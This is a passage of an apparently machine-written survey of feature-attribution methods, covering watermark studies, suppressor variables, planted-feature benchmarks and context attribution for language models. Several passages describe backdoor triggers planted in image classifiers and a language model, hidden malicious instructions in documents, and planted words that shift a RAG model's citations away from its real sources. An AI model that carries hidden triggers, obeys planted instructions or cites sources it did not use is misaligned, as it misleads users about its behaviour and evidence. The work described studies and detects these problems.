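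Clark and colleagues had every test picture with and without the watermark, so they could have measured the watermark's effect on the output by subtracting one output from the other, then compared that difference with the attribution scores. They report accuracy and attribution scores but not the change in output for each picture, so it isn't clear how much of the scores' emphasis on the watermark was a mistake. Lapuschkin and colleagues did change the pictures and check the output, which is why their horse example remains good evidence about that classifier.

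Comparing the two kinds of network trained with watermarks gives stronger evidence against the maps. When the mark was a clue in training, the networks' score fell from 92.3 to 79.0 once it stopped being one, so they clearly relied on it. The networks trained with the mark on half the pictures of each animal scored between 88.6 and 89.2 on all three tests, so it can't have affected their ranking of the pictures much. Yet Integrated Gradients gave the watermark almost as much emphasis in these networks (1.72) as in those that relied on it (1.89). An engineer who saw only the maps would probably suspect both kinds of network of using the watermark as a shortcut.

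Ignoring the signs of the scores may have hidden part of the difference, as it hid the effect of randomising the weights for Integrated Gradients. If a network uses the watermark as a clue, the mark should consistently push the output towards "dog", and signed scores might show this. The study also used only one simple type of network and the methods' default settings, so other combinations of network and settings might do better.

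A map might highlight the watermark for another reason when the network was trained with it on half the images of each animal. The mark is translucent, so parts of the animal can show through, and the network may have learned to subtract the mark to recover what is underneath. It would then be using the watermark only to stop it from affecting the answer.

### Features that only cancel noise

A feature used in this way is a suppressor, like the clinic's room thermometer. Let y be how far a patient's temperature is above normal, and s the error that the room adds to the patient's reading. The patient's thermometer gives x₁ = y + s, and the room thermometer gives x₂ = s. A model that computes x₁ − x₂ recovers y exactly. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) introduces the problem with the same equations.

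Suppose the patient is 1 degree above normal and the room adds 3 (a very hot room, but it keeps the arithmetic simple). The readings are 4 and 3, and the model's output is 1. With a baseline of zero, the scores are:

score of x₁ = 1 × (4 − 0) = 4

score of x₂ = −1 × (3 − 0) = −3

Leave-one-out, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients all give these scores. In a room that adds 10, the scores would be 11 and −10, although the patient and the output are the same. Yet x₂ alone carries no information about whether the patient has a fever.

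Stefan Haufe, who also worked on the watermark study, thinks such scores are misleading. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe and colleagues propose that a feature get a nonzero score only if it is statistically associated with the target, which is what the model is supposed to predict. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defends this as a minimal assumption people make when given an explanation. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because blood pressure normally varies with age, a good model may use age to adjust the reading. A doctor who saw a high score for age could wrongly conclude that older patients are more likely to have the disease.

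The same problem affects audits for discrimination. A hiring model might use sex only to remove the influence of sex from another feature, and an auditor who saw a high score for sex could mistake this for discrimination. Counterfactuals can mislead too. Changing the room thermometer's reading from 3 to 0 would raise the model's output from 1 to 4, but it wouldn't give the patient a fever. Deletion tests don't help, because removing a suppressor makes the model less accurate, so a method that gives the suppressor a high score looks faithful.

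Attribution scores also don't distinguish a suppressor from a misleading clue, as *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) points out. An engineer needs to know the difference because a network that uses a watermark as a clue will fail when the watermark disappears. If the network instead subtracts the watermark, it may work well whether or not the mark is present, and forcing it to ignore the mark could make it less accurate.

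Others think the score of −3 is correct. Chen and colleagues argue that attributions should be true to the model in most applications, because the aim is usually to explain the model itself. The clinic's model does subtract x₂, so if the second thermometer broke and showed 0, the output would jump to 4, and whoever maintains the system should know that. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also want an explanation to describe how the model produces its prediction, even when the model relies on correlations that it shouldn't.

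Much of the dispute comes from two meanings of "changing x₂". If the room gets warmer, both readings rise and the output stays the same, so Haufe and colleagues can say the model is unaffected by the room. Their opponents can say the model depends on the second reading, because changing that reading alone changes the output. Critics object that this second kind of change can create combinations that never occur. Sarpong and Commey describe a similar split over Shapley values. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version, which changes features independently, for almost all uses. Aas, Jullum and Løland reject it for risk management because it tests the model on unrealistic inputs.

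The observational version, which uses likely values instead, doesn't remove the suppressor's score either. Suppose y and s are independent and follow normal distributions with mean zero and the same spread. Someone who knows only that x₁ is 4 would expect y to be 2, since half of the reading is probably due to the room. Learning that x₂ is 3 lowers the estimate to 1. If x₁ comes first, it gets 2 and x₂ gets −1. If x₂ comes first, it gets 0 and x₁ gets 1. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of 1.5 for x₁ and −0.5 for x₂.

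Haufe and colleagues favour a method called Pattern, which relates each feature separately to the output of a linear model. The room thermometer gets a score of zero because its reading doesn't vary with the output. Later versions extend the idea to more complicated models. But *cc-Shapley* (2026) warns that looking at one feature at a time misses information that only appears in combination. For example, the fraud system flags a payment when exactly one of two facts is true. If neither fact predicts the flag alone, a rule that gives scores only to features individually associated with the output would give both facts zero.

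Even in the clinic, x₂ is uninformative by itself but becomes informative once the first reading is known. Among patients whose first reading is 4, the second reading shows exactly who has a fever. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* acknowledges this kind of dependence but argues that it is often of little practical interest and needs a different interpretation from a direct association. That is reasonable for a doctor looking for signs of disease, but an engineer deciding which thermometer the clinic can do without needs to know about the dependence.

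One way to serve both is to report, for each feature, whether the model uses it and whether it is associated with the target on its own. *Feature salience* describes a method of this kind. The room thermometer would be reported as used but not associated with the target, as expected of a suppressor. But each fact in the fraud system could get the same result, so the user would also have to test features in combination.

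## How do methods fare when the right answer is built in?

In the watermark experiments, nobody could say how much emphasis a method should give the watermark, because the networks could use the animal, the watermark or both. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing the data so that only a known feature predicts the label, which forces any accurate model to use that feature. They can also build the model by hand, so that they know exactly what it computes. Both approaches give researchers a known answer, called a planted ground truth, against which to check a method's scores.

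### Planting a feature in the data

Adding a watermark to every picture in one class doesn't guarantee that a model will rely on it, because the model can still get the label right from the rest of the picture. Zhou and colleagues found this problem in an earlier benchmark, which put dogs and birds on backgrounds that matched their labels perfectly and treated the background as the correct answer. A model trained on those pictures could label them accurately from either the background alone or the animal alone.

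Their remedy is to spoil the original labels first. With two classes, they keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. A model that ignores the planted feature then has an expected accuracy of at most

max(r, 1 − r)

At r = 0.5 the labels are random, so the limit is 50%. They then alter the pictures in one of the new classes, and any model that does much better than 50% must be using the alteration. To score an attribution map, they calculate how much of it falls where the alteration can appear:

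share = sum of |scores| inside the region / sum of |scores| over the whole picture

They argue that the share should be close to 1 for a nearly perfect model. The region has to include every place where any class could have an alteration, because a model can also base its decision on the absence of a watermark.

They trained 100 networks on pairs of similar bird species, using blurring, brightness changes, hue shifts, pixel noise or watermarks as the alteration. Seventy of the networks were more than 95% accurate. SHAP did best of the five methods tested on them, but it put only 69% of its score inside regions that covered 40% of the picture on average, where a random map would have put 40%. For most combinations of method and alteration, this share did not clearly rise as the networks became more accurate during training, even though the extra accuracy could only have come from the alteration.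 Maps often showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence, so they could mislead anyone asking why a picture had been labelled negative.

A share of 1 may be too strict a target for some of these alterations. A network can detect that part of a photograph is too bright by comparing it with the rest, which would make the rest a suppressor. A watermark is easier to recognise without such a comparison, so the watermark results are probably the fairer test.

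Zhou and colleagues did the same with beer reviews. They gave the reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. A recurrent network with an attention layer learned to predict the labels with over 97% accuracy. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. In a harder version, only the articles in the second half of each review matched the label. Over 11 training runs, these articles received 12.0% of the attention on average, and the uninformative ones in the first half received about 12.6%.

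Recurrent networks mix information between positions, so this one may have picked up the articles from neighbouring words. That would explain the low weights, but a reader who used them to judge which words mattered would still be wrong. Models that select a few words and classify the review from those alone did much better. They nearly always picked articles, though in the harder version they also picked some of the uninformative ones.

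### Rules that combine several features

A model may also rely on several features together. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) used small synthetic pictures, each with a black background and up to three white objects: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. The researchers trained each network to follow one of seven rules by choosing which combinations of objects got which label. They then tested each network on new pictures of every combination its rule covered, to confirm that it had learned the rule.

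A map counted as successful if more than half of its total score fell on the relevant objects. When the rule depended on one object, most of the ten methods passed on average, but the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, deconvolution and guided backpropagation did not. Adding irrelevant objects to a picture lowered the share of the score on relevant objects, even though the rule hadn't changed. When the rule combined objects, the average share was mostly below half. Integrated Gradients highlighted essentially every object whatever the rule was, so a user couldn't have worked out the rule from its maps.

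For some of the harder rules, the official answer is open to dispute. Under one of them, if the small box is present, the output is 1 when the large box is there too and 0 when it isn't. If the small box is absent, the output depends on the letter, with A giving 0 and B giving 1. Suppose a picture has the small box and an A but no large box, so the output is 0. Under the benchmark, a map should highlight the small box. But removing either the small box or the A still gives 0, so every object in the picture has a leave-one-out score of zero. It is reasonable to call the small box relevant because it determines which part of the rule applies, but that is a choice of definition.

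The simplest combined rule, which outputs 1 only if both boxes are present, doesn't have this problem. When a picture contains both boxes and a letter, the boxes are clearly what matters. Even with this rule, only one version of layer-wise relevance propagation passed on all such pictures.

### Planted words and triggers

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted shortcuts in text. They took real film reviews and online comments, inserted invented words into some of them, and set the labels of those texts by one of three rules:

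- One word: a single invented word gives away the label.
- Word in context: the word counts only if another special word is also present.
- Ordered pair: two invented words are present, and their order gives away the label.

They also checked that the models had learned the shortcuts. On new texts whose labels followed the rule, these models were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained on the original data scored 50%. The table shows, for short film reviews, the share of the shortcut's words that each method ranked first for the first rule, or in the top two for the others. The LSTM is a recurrent network, and BERT is an early transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models.

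| Method | LSTM: one word | LSTM: in context | LSTM: ordered pair | BERT: one word | BERT: in context | BERT: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

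The length of the gradient was the best choice for BERT but the worst for the LSTM on the two-word shortcuts. A perfect result on one-word shortcuts also did little to predict the result on two-word ones. On longer reviews, multiplying the gradient by the input found the single word every time in the LSTM, but its score fell to 0.35 when the shortcut was a word in context.

Small settings mattered just as much. The gradient for a word is a vector with one entry for each dimension of the vector that represents the word. Using the gradient vector's length gave 0.99 for BERT and the single word, but averaging its entries gave only about 0.4. On the same test with longer reviews, Integrated Gradients scored 0.59 with a baseline of zeros, 0.99 with BERT's symbol for a hidden word and 0.28 with its symbol for padding. Each figure comes from a single trained model, and both models are old, so the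 ranking is mostly of historical interest. But a claim that Integrated Gradients "works on text" is incomplete without the model and baseline used.

In security research, a trojan is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, used trojans to test attribution on ordinary photographs. They pasted a small picture, such as a smiley face, into one in 3,000 training images and relabelled those images, for example as bullfrogs. The trained network then classified 95.8% of new images containing the smiley as bullfrogs. The four pasted-picture triggers worked 92% to 98% of the time.

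They applied 16 methods to 100 images containing triggers and correlated each map with the trigger's outline. Only Occlusion consistently beat an edge detector. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the output falls. The plain gradient, LIME and three others did modestly better than the edge detector on average.

The correlation may underrate some maps, though. If the network recognises a smiley by its eyes, a correct map would highlight only the eyes and match the full outline poorly. The share that Zhou and colleagues use avoids this problem because it measures only how much of the score falls inside the region, so the map doesn't have to fill it.

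### Did the model learn the planted rule?

Zhang and colleagues argue that a model can be accurate without using every feature planted in its data, so designing the data isn't enough to establish the right answer. In their example, objects at the centre and at the edge of a picture were both meant to matter, but the trained network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. A correct map would have left the centre blank, and a benchmark that counted both as relevant would have scored that map as wrong.

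How serious this is depends on the benchmark's design. Random labels ensure that an accurate model uses the planted region, but don't show which part it uses. Testing every combination of objects, as Kim and colleagues do, shows which objects change the output. Both are better than inferring the rule from high accuracy alone, but some newer benchmarks use neither. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) puts geometric shapes on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books and calls it reasonable to assume that the model uses the shape. Researchers also still plant features in other kinds of data. For example, *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) is a software package that inserts them at known points in time series.

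Zhang and colleagues' own solution was their hand-built, pixel-counting network, which reports the most common of several target colours. Its basic step checks whether a whole number x is greater than i:

above(x, i) = max(0, max(0, x − i) − max(0, x − i − 1))

The function above(x, i) gives 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. Subtracting above(x, N) from above(x, N − 1) leaves 1 only when x equals N. The network does this for a pixel's red, green and blue values, adds the three results, subtracts 2 and replaces anything negative with zero. The result is 1 only if all three values match the target colour. Ordinary network layers can do all of this. Every pixel of a target colour counts equally.

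A method passed if its F1 score was at least 0.5. F1 combines how much of the map falls on relevant pixels with how much of the relevant area the map covers. Integrated Gradients and Occlusion passed when the baseline was the pictures' actual background, a very dark grey, but failed when it was pure black. LIME's result depended on which program divided the picture into patches. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often got the signs wrong.

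These failures arise partly because the methods measure relevance differently from the benchmark. Its answer key defines relevance by adding pixels to the grey background or removing them from it, so grey is the right baseline by construction. An ordinary photograph has no such background to use as a baseline. The hand-built network is also unusual, since few trained networks would respond to one exact shade and ignore similar ones.

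*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) uses hand-built networks like a programmer's unit tests, each isolating one behaviour. In one test, some inputs add the same amount to every class's score, so they can't affect the final probabilities and should get an importance score of zero. DeepLIFT, which traces differences from a baseline back through the network, should pass easily, but the version in Captum, a popular software library, had an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step applied in the wrong place, and correcting it brought the error to zero. With a trained network, it would have been much harder to tell whether the method, the software or the model was at fault.

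Another test used a language model with a billion parameters, trained to give a fixed one-character reply whenever a rare English word appeared in the prompt. Lee and colleagues made two versions, both of which responded to the word every time. When words were scored by removing them one at a time, the trigger's share of the positive attribution was 0.078 in the first version and 1.000 in the second. The trigger dominated only in the second version, whose more aggressive training had badly damaged its other abilities, cutting its accuracy on school maths problems from about 50% to 8%. In the first version, other words in the prompt probably affected the output too, so the trigger's low score isn't necessarily a mistake.

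### When the answer key is another attribution method

Even with a hand-built network, someone has to define the correct scores. Suppose income adds 10 points to a credit score, but a flag on the account cancels those points. With both present, the total change from the baseline is zero. For conflicts like this, the answer key in XAI-Units lists +10 for income and −10 for the flag, which is the result of adding income first and then the flag. If the flag is added first, both features get zero. Shapley values average the two orders, which gives +5 and −5. Gradient methods give both features zero in the hand-built network.

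All three sets of scores add up to zero, as they should. Against the key, though, the squared error per feature is 25 for Shapley values and 100 for the gradient methods. In the actual test, the average errors were 0.055 for sampled Shapley values and 0.175 for Integrated Gradients, a ratio not far from the example's one in four. So most of the Shapley error probably comes from the difference in definition.

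*AGOP-IxG* (2026) has a similar problem. It proposes a method based on multiplying the input by the gradient, which is also how it computes the correct answer on its non-linear test data. This gives methods of that kind an advantage.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues get the answer key from the trained model, using the leave-one-out score for each part of the input as its correct score. This avoids Zhang and colleagues' objection, because the key follows whatever the model learned, even if the model is often wrong. Their images are silhouettes of computer-generated birds with six parts, such as a beak and a tail. The dataset they adapted includes birds with parts missing, so that removing a part wouldn't produce a strange input. For time series, they trace each bird's outline and record its distance from the centre. For tables, they use three features with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01,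 and "remove" a feature by lowering it one step.

The table shows how closely each method's scores overlapped with the answer key, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers tested nine methods, but no more than six on any one kind of data. RISE hides random parts of the input, LORE fits a decision tree to similar inputs, and T-SHAP adapts SHAP to stretches of time.

| Method | Images | Tables | Time series |
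|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.980 | – |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | 0.642 | – |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.636 | – |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.560 | 0.442 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.342 | 0.601 | 0.007 |
| RISE | 0.343 | – | 0.522 |
| LORE | – | 0.784 | – |
| T-SHAP, sliding windows | – | – | 0.424 |
| T-SHAP, regions of interest | – | – | 0.386 |

None of the methods came close to the built-in answer on images or time series. On images, the results varied far more between pictures than between methods, and the ranking depended on the measure. LIME came last on overlap but first, with a score of 0.93, on a measure of how well a map separates relevant pixels from randomly chosen ones. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute this to LIME's patches, which separate the bird from the background without showing which part of the bird mattered.

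The answer key almost guarantees the gradient's 0.98 on tables, so the score is weak evidence that the gradient is the better method. Lowering a feature by 0.01 changes the output by about 0.01 times the gradient, and the 0.01 disappears when the scores are scaled to add up to 1. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and Kernel SHAP instead measure the effect of moving a feature from zero to its actual value.

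Leave-one-out scores are a flawed answer key when two parts are redundant, like the two facts in the OR version of the fraud system. Suppose a network gives a bird species a score of 0.9 if the picture shows its beak or its tail, and adds 0.1 if it shows its feet. A picture with all three gets a score of 1, and removing only the beak or only the tail doesn't change that score.

| Part | Leave-one-out | Key, scaled to add up to 1 | Shapley value |
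|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Tail | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Feet | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |

The overlap takes the smaller of the two scores for each part and adds them up:

overlap = min(0, 0.45) + min(0, 0.45) + min(1, 0.10) = 0.10

Shapley values would get 0.10 out of 1, even though they correctly attribute most of the output to the beak and tail. A method that named only the feet would get a perfect score. If the feet had no effect either, every score in the key would be zero, leaving nothing to compare with. The problem disappears when a network needs both parts, as in the AND version, because leave-one-out and Shapley values then agree once scaled.

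XAI-Units makes the opposite choice in its OR test, where the answer key divides the credit equally among the inputs when all of them are true. Leave-one-out would fail that test but get a perfect score on Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' test, and both models can be fully inspected.

For birds with six parts, a researcher could avoid the choice by running the network on all 2⁶ = 64 combinations of each bird's parts. Those 64 outputs are enough to calculate leave-one-out scores, Shapley values and the smallest sets of parts sufficient for the prediction. The researcher could then compare each method's results with the quantity it is meant to estimate.

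### Would the results carry over to real features?

Planted features are usually simple and easy to see. A method that finds a smiley face may miss a slight difference between two hospitals' scanners. Kim and colleagues therefore treat their results as a rough upper bound on how well a method will do in practice. When they replaced the black backgrounds with photographs of baseball stadiums, the worst-case scores fell for every kind of rule. Even when only one object mattered, no method's worst-case score came near the threshold.

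Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of visibility by making the same alteration fainter or stronger. SHAP was better at finding watermarks when they were more visible. The other methods showed no consistent trend, but none of them reliably found the faint alterations, the ones an engineer is most likely to overlook.

A failure on an easy planted feature is usually more informative than a success, but failures don't always carry over to trained networks either. On the test with cancelling features, Integrated Gradients had an error of 0.175 on the hand-built network and 0.060 on networks trained for the same task. Lee and colleagues suspect that trained networks spread the cancellation over many neurons, so fewer gradients fall to zero.

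Someone who planted a feature also knows what to look for in the map. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models that demonstrably relied on a planted artefact, then tested whether explanations would reveal it to a user who didn't know what it was. The methods they tested, including feature attribution, were ineffective, especially when the artefact didn't stand out as an object, as with a blurred background. Attribution methods also sometimes wrongly indicated that a model relied on the artefact.

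*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a follow-up from the same year, is more positive, and its subtitle says that some explanations "may be effective" for this purpose. But studies like these can compare a model that has the fault with one that doesn't, while an engineer usually has only one model and no fault-free version to compare it with.

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing any method before using it on a real model. The engineer trains a model that has to use a known feature, then checks whether the method highlights it. To make the test realistic, the engineer could plant a faint or spread-out feature, train a second model without it, and give the maps from both models to a colleague who doesn't know what was planted or in which model.

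## Which passages of a prompt did an answer depend on?

People often give a language model several documents and ask a question about them. The features to score are then sentences, paragraphs or whole documents, and the output is a long text instead of a single label. The model may also have learned the answer in training, and might then have given the same reply without the documents.

To measure how much a long answer depended on a passage, researchers calculate the probability of the answer with the full prompt, then delete the passage and calculate the probability of the same answer again. A language model assigns a probability to each next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. To study one sentence of the answer, researchers multiply only the probabilities of that sentence's tokens, each given all the text before it.

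Deleting a sentence usually leaves readable text, so it is a less drastic edit than painting over pixels, but it can change the meaning of what remains. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a text in which John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and "He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John instead.

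### Supporting an answer and causing it

Many AI products add citations to their answers. A cited passage supports a statement if a reader could conclude from the passage that the statement is true. A passage caused a statement if the model wrote the statement because of that passage. When a model misreads a passage and writes something false as a result, that passage caused the statement even though no passage supports it.

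A citation can also be correct even if the model didn't use the cited passage. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat et al., 2024) describes a model that is asked for the capital of Germany and given two documents, one saying that the capital is Berlin and one about Berlin's nightlife. The model might take the answer from the first document and cite it, or it might answer from what it learned in training and then cite the first document because it gives the same answer. The output is the same in both cases, so a reader can't tell from it whether the model used the document.

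Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily a model's citations can be changed. A 7-billion-parameter model answered questions from five passages and cited one passage for each sentence of its answer. They then copied four words from an answer onto the end of a passage the model hadn't cited for it, and ran the model again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about him. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead.

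The planted words moved 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of citations on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, and 2.9% on a set about other web pages. The comparison rate was zero because the prompt without those words was identical to the original. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three versions of the model that other teams had trained with rewards for correct final answers. None was clearly better, and the experiment would probably have detected an improvement of 7 percentage points.

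These results show that citations partly follow matching words. The planted words also gave the model something new to copy, so the results don't establish what the original answers depended on. A more direct check is to delete the cited passage and see whether the answer becomes less likely.

### Fitting a line to random deletions

ContextCite makes many such deletions and estimates the effect of every passage from them. It works as follows.

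1. Split the documents into d passages, usually sentences.
2. Choose a random subset by keeping each passage with probability ½, and delete the rest.
3. Calculate p, the probability of the original answer given only the passages kept.
4. Convert p to log-odds, log[p / (1 − p)]. A probability has to stay between 0 and 1, but log-odds can take any value, which suits a linear model better.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, typically 32 to 256 times, and fit a linear model to the results.

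The linear model has the same form as LIME's, except that every altered input counts equally. Each passage gets a weight w, which is its attribution score. The fitting procedure, called LASSO, adds a penalty to the squared prediction error:

λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

The penalty, whose strength is λ, pushes the weights of unimportant passages to exactly zero.

In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored 98 sentences using only 32 subsets. Ordinary regression couldn't determine 98 weights from 32 results, but regression with the penalty can when only a few sentences matter. If k passages out of d matter, the number of subsets needed grows roughly in proportion to k × log d. ContextCite takes about 32 times as much computation as generating the answer, although the runs can happen in parallel and the same runs can be used for every sentence of the answer.

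Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested it on question answering and news summaries with two small models, Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 subsets, it matched or beat attention weights, gradients and text similarity, both at finding passages whose removal made the answer less likely and at predicting the effect of random deletions. Attention weights came close on Llama but did poorly on Phi. Both tests measure the effect of deleting text, which favours a method that is itself based on deletions.

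In another test, documents contained hidden malicious instructions, and ContextCite ranked the instruction as the most influential passage more than 95% of the time. In one case counted as a failure, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about a town in New York, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire rather than to the hidden instruction. The model refused even without the instruction, so ContextCite was probably right.

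### When two passages state the same fact

Suppose a prompt contains two articles about a little-known bridge, and both say it opened in 1932. The user asks for the year, and the model answers "1932". This answer has a probability of 0.95 if the prompt includes at least one article and 0.05 if it includes neither. The table compares these probabilities with the predictions of ContextCite's linear model, fitted without a penalty to all four combinations of included and omitted articles.

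| Articles kept | Actual probability of "1932" | Linear model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| First only | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Second only | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.19 |

As in the OR version of the fraud system, both leave-one-out scores are zero, yet deleting both articles makes the answer very unlikely.

ContextCite does better, giving each article a weight of 2.94, because some of its random subsets omit both. But its linear model wrongly predicts that deleting one article would lower the probability from 0.99 to 0.81. ContextCite is also less reliable when more articles repeat the same fact. If five articles state the year, each random subset has only a 1 in 32 chance of omitting all five, so a run with 32 subsets has about a 36% chance of containing no such subset.

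Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated facts can make the linear model fail. They suggest leaving a few random deletions out of the fitting and checking how well the fitted weights predict their effects. This check helps only if some of those deletions remove every copy of a repeated fact. A user who suspects repetition can group the passages that state the same fact and delete them together.

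### Making leave-one-out cheaper

Leave-one-out scores, here the drop in the answer's log-probability when a passage is removed, are still useful when passages don't repeat each other, but they take a lot of compute for a long prompt with many passages. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) combines several ways to reduce the compute needed.

The first is to reuse calculations. A language model processes text from left to right, so deleting the tenth passage doesn't affect its calculations for the first nine. This halves the work in theory, and made scoring about 1.6 times as fast in practice.

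Another approach is to score whole paragraphs first by deleting them, then score sentences only within the highest-scoring paragraphs. This assumes that a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the two had a correlation of 0.97 on questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles.

A smaller model from the same family can also score the passages, since this only requires calculating how likely the large model's answer is with and without each passage. On the same questions, the scores from an 8-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.94 with those of the large model, and even a 1-billion-parameter model reached 0.88. The small model can instead shortlist passages for the large one to score again.

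Together, these shortcuts can make scoring more than 300 times faster, and about 30 times faster than generating the answer. But they approximate leave-one-out scores, so they have the same problem with repeated facts. If the two articles about the bridge were separate paragraphs, both could score near zero in the first round and drop out before AttriBoT scored any of their sentences. If only one dropped out, the other would then look like the only source of the answer.

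Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, estimate all the leave-one-out scores by partly suppressing many tokens at once and measuring the model's response. Beyond a certain prompt length, a longer prompt needs no more runs, though halving the permitted error slightly more than doubles the number. They prove that no method using the same kind of information can do better by more than a constant factor. The method's accuracy guarantee requires complicated interactions between tokens to have little effect, which they found plausible in tests on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The method also requires access to the model's internals.

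### Tracing influence through the model's own text

A passage can affect a sentence indirectly, through something the model wrote earlier. Suppose a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that ContextCite may find no source for the second sentence, because it keeps the first sentence fixed while deleting passages. The model can still work out the age from the first sentence when the passage with the birth year is deleted.

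In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) use a method called CAGE to estimate how much an answer depended on each part of the prompt. For each sentence the model wrote, they use an ordinary attribution method to score the influence of all the text before it, including the model's own earlier sentences. They set negative scores to zero and scale the rest to add up to 1. Then they multiply the scaled scores along each path from the answer back to the prompt and add up the products.

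Suppose the prompt gives the birth year in one sentence and the current year in another. The model's first sentence gets 0.9 of its credit from the birth year and 0.1 from the current year. The model's second sentence gets 0.6 from its first sentence and 0.4 directly from the current year.

birth year = 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54

current year = 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46

Looking only at direct influence would give the birth year nothing. For longer answers, if A is the table of direct shares, the total influence is

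A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix and each power of A adds paths that are one step longer.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on maths word problems to which they had added irrelevant sentences. They counted an original sentence as covered if its share of the credit was between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. Across four models and five underlying attribution methods, CAGE covered more sentences than direct influence alone in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average improvement of 40% and a maximum of 134%. It also did better on every deletion test, by averages of 11% to 16% in the main experiments.

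When the underlying method replaced one sentence at a time, coverage on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 0.19 to only 0.44, so most of the original sentences still fell outside the range. The target is also debatable, because a model needn't rely equally on every sentence of a problem. The deletion tests don't assume equal reliance, so they are better evidence that tracing indirect influence helps.

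Scaling also hides how much a sentence depended on the prompt as a whole. The prompt's scores for each explained sentence always add up to 1, even if the model wrote that sentence mostly from memory, so CAGE can show only each passage's share of the prompt's influence.

### When only the text is available

All these methods need either the model's internals or the probability of the original answer, and some companies provide neither. One alternative is to delete part of the prompt, collect several new answers and count how many differ from the original. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) does this with a puzzle that asks for an answer in hours. With the full prompt, the model answered "1" all five times. Without the request for hours, it answered "60" four times and "30" once, so all five answers changed. Counting changed answers works well when the answer is a number, but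 a model may phrase a long answer differently each time even if the prompt stays the same.

Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, train a separate network to distinguish a model's real prompt-response pairs from mismatched ones. A second network uses the first to select the prompt sentences that best fit a given sentence of the response. Training takes 20,000 queries to the model, but explaining a new prompt takes none. A version of LIME that uses only text needs up to 1,000 queries per prompt. At that maximum, the new method uses fewer queries in total after 20 prompts.

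In the test, models wrote short biographies from lists of facts. Each model then received either only the selected facts or the list without them, and another AI model judged whether a sentence of the biography had survived. The table shows how well sentences survived with only the selected facts, minus how well they survived without them. Higher is better.

| How the facts were selected | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
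|---|---|---|
| Trained networks | 0.108 | 0.228 |
| LIME, text only | 0.131 | 0.250 |
| The model scoring its own prompt | 0.066 | 0.289 |
| Matching words | 0.060 | 0.180 |
| Random | −0.244 | −0.283 |

The trained networks came close to LIME with much less computation per prompt, but Gemma did better by scoring its own prompt. The ranking also depends on the measure. When Rezaee and colleagues used the probability of the original sentence instead of the AI judge, word matching scored 0.725 for both models, against 0.124 and 0.204 for the trained networks. Word matching did well partly because these biographies repeat the wording of the facts.

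The method also mainly learns which prompt and response sentences tend to go together, which is closer to finding sentences that support the response than finding those that caused it. Rezaee and colleagues call the method observational and treat the selected sentences only as evidence of possible causes.

### What the model already knew

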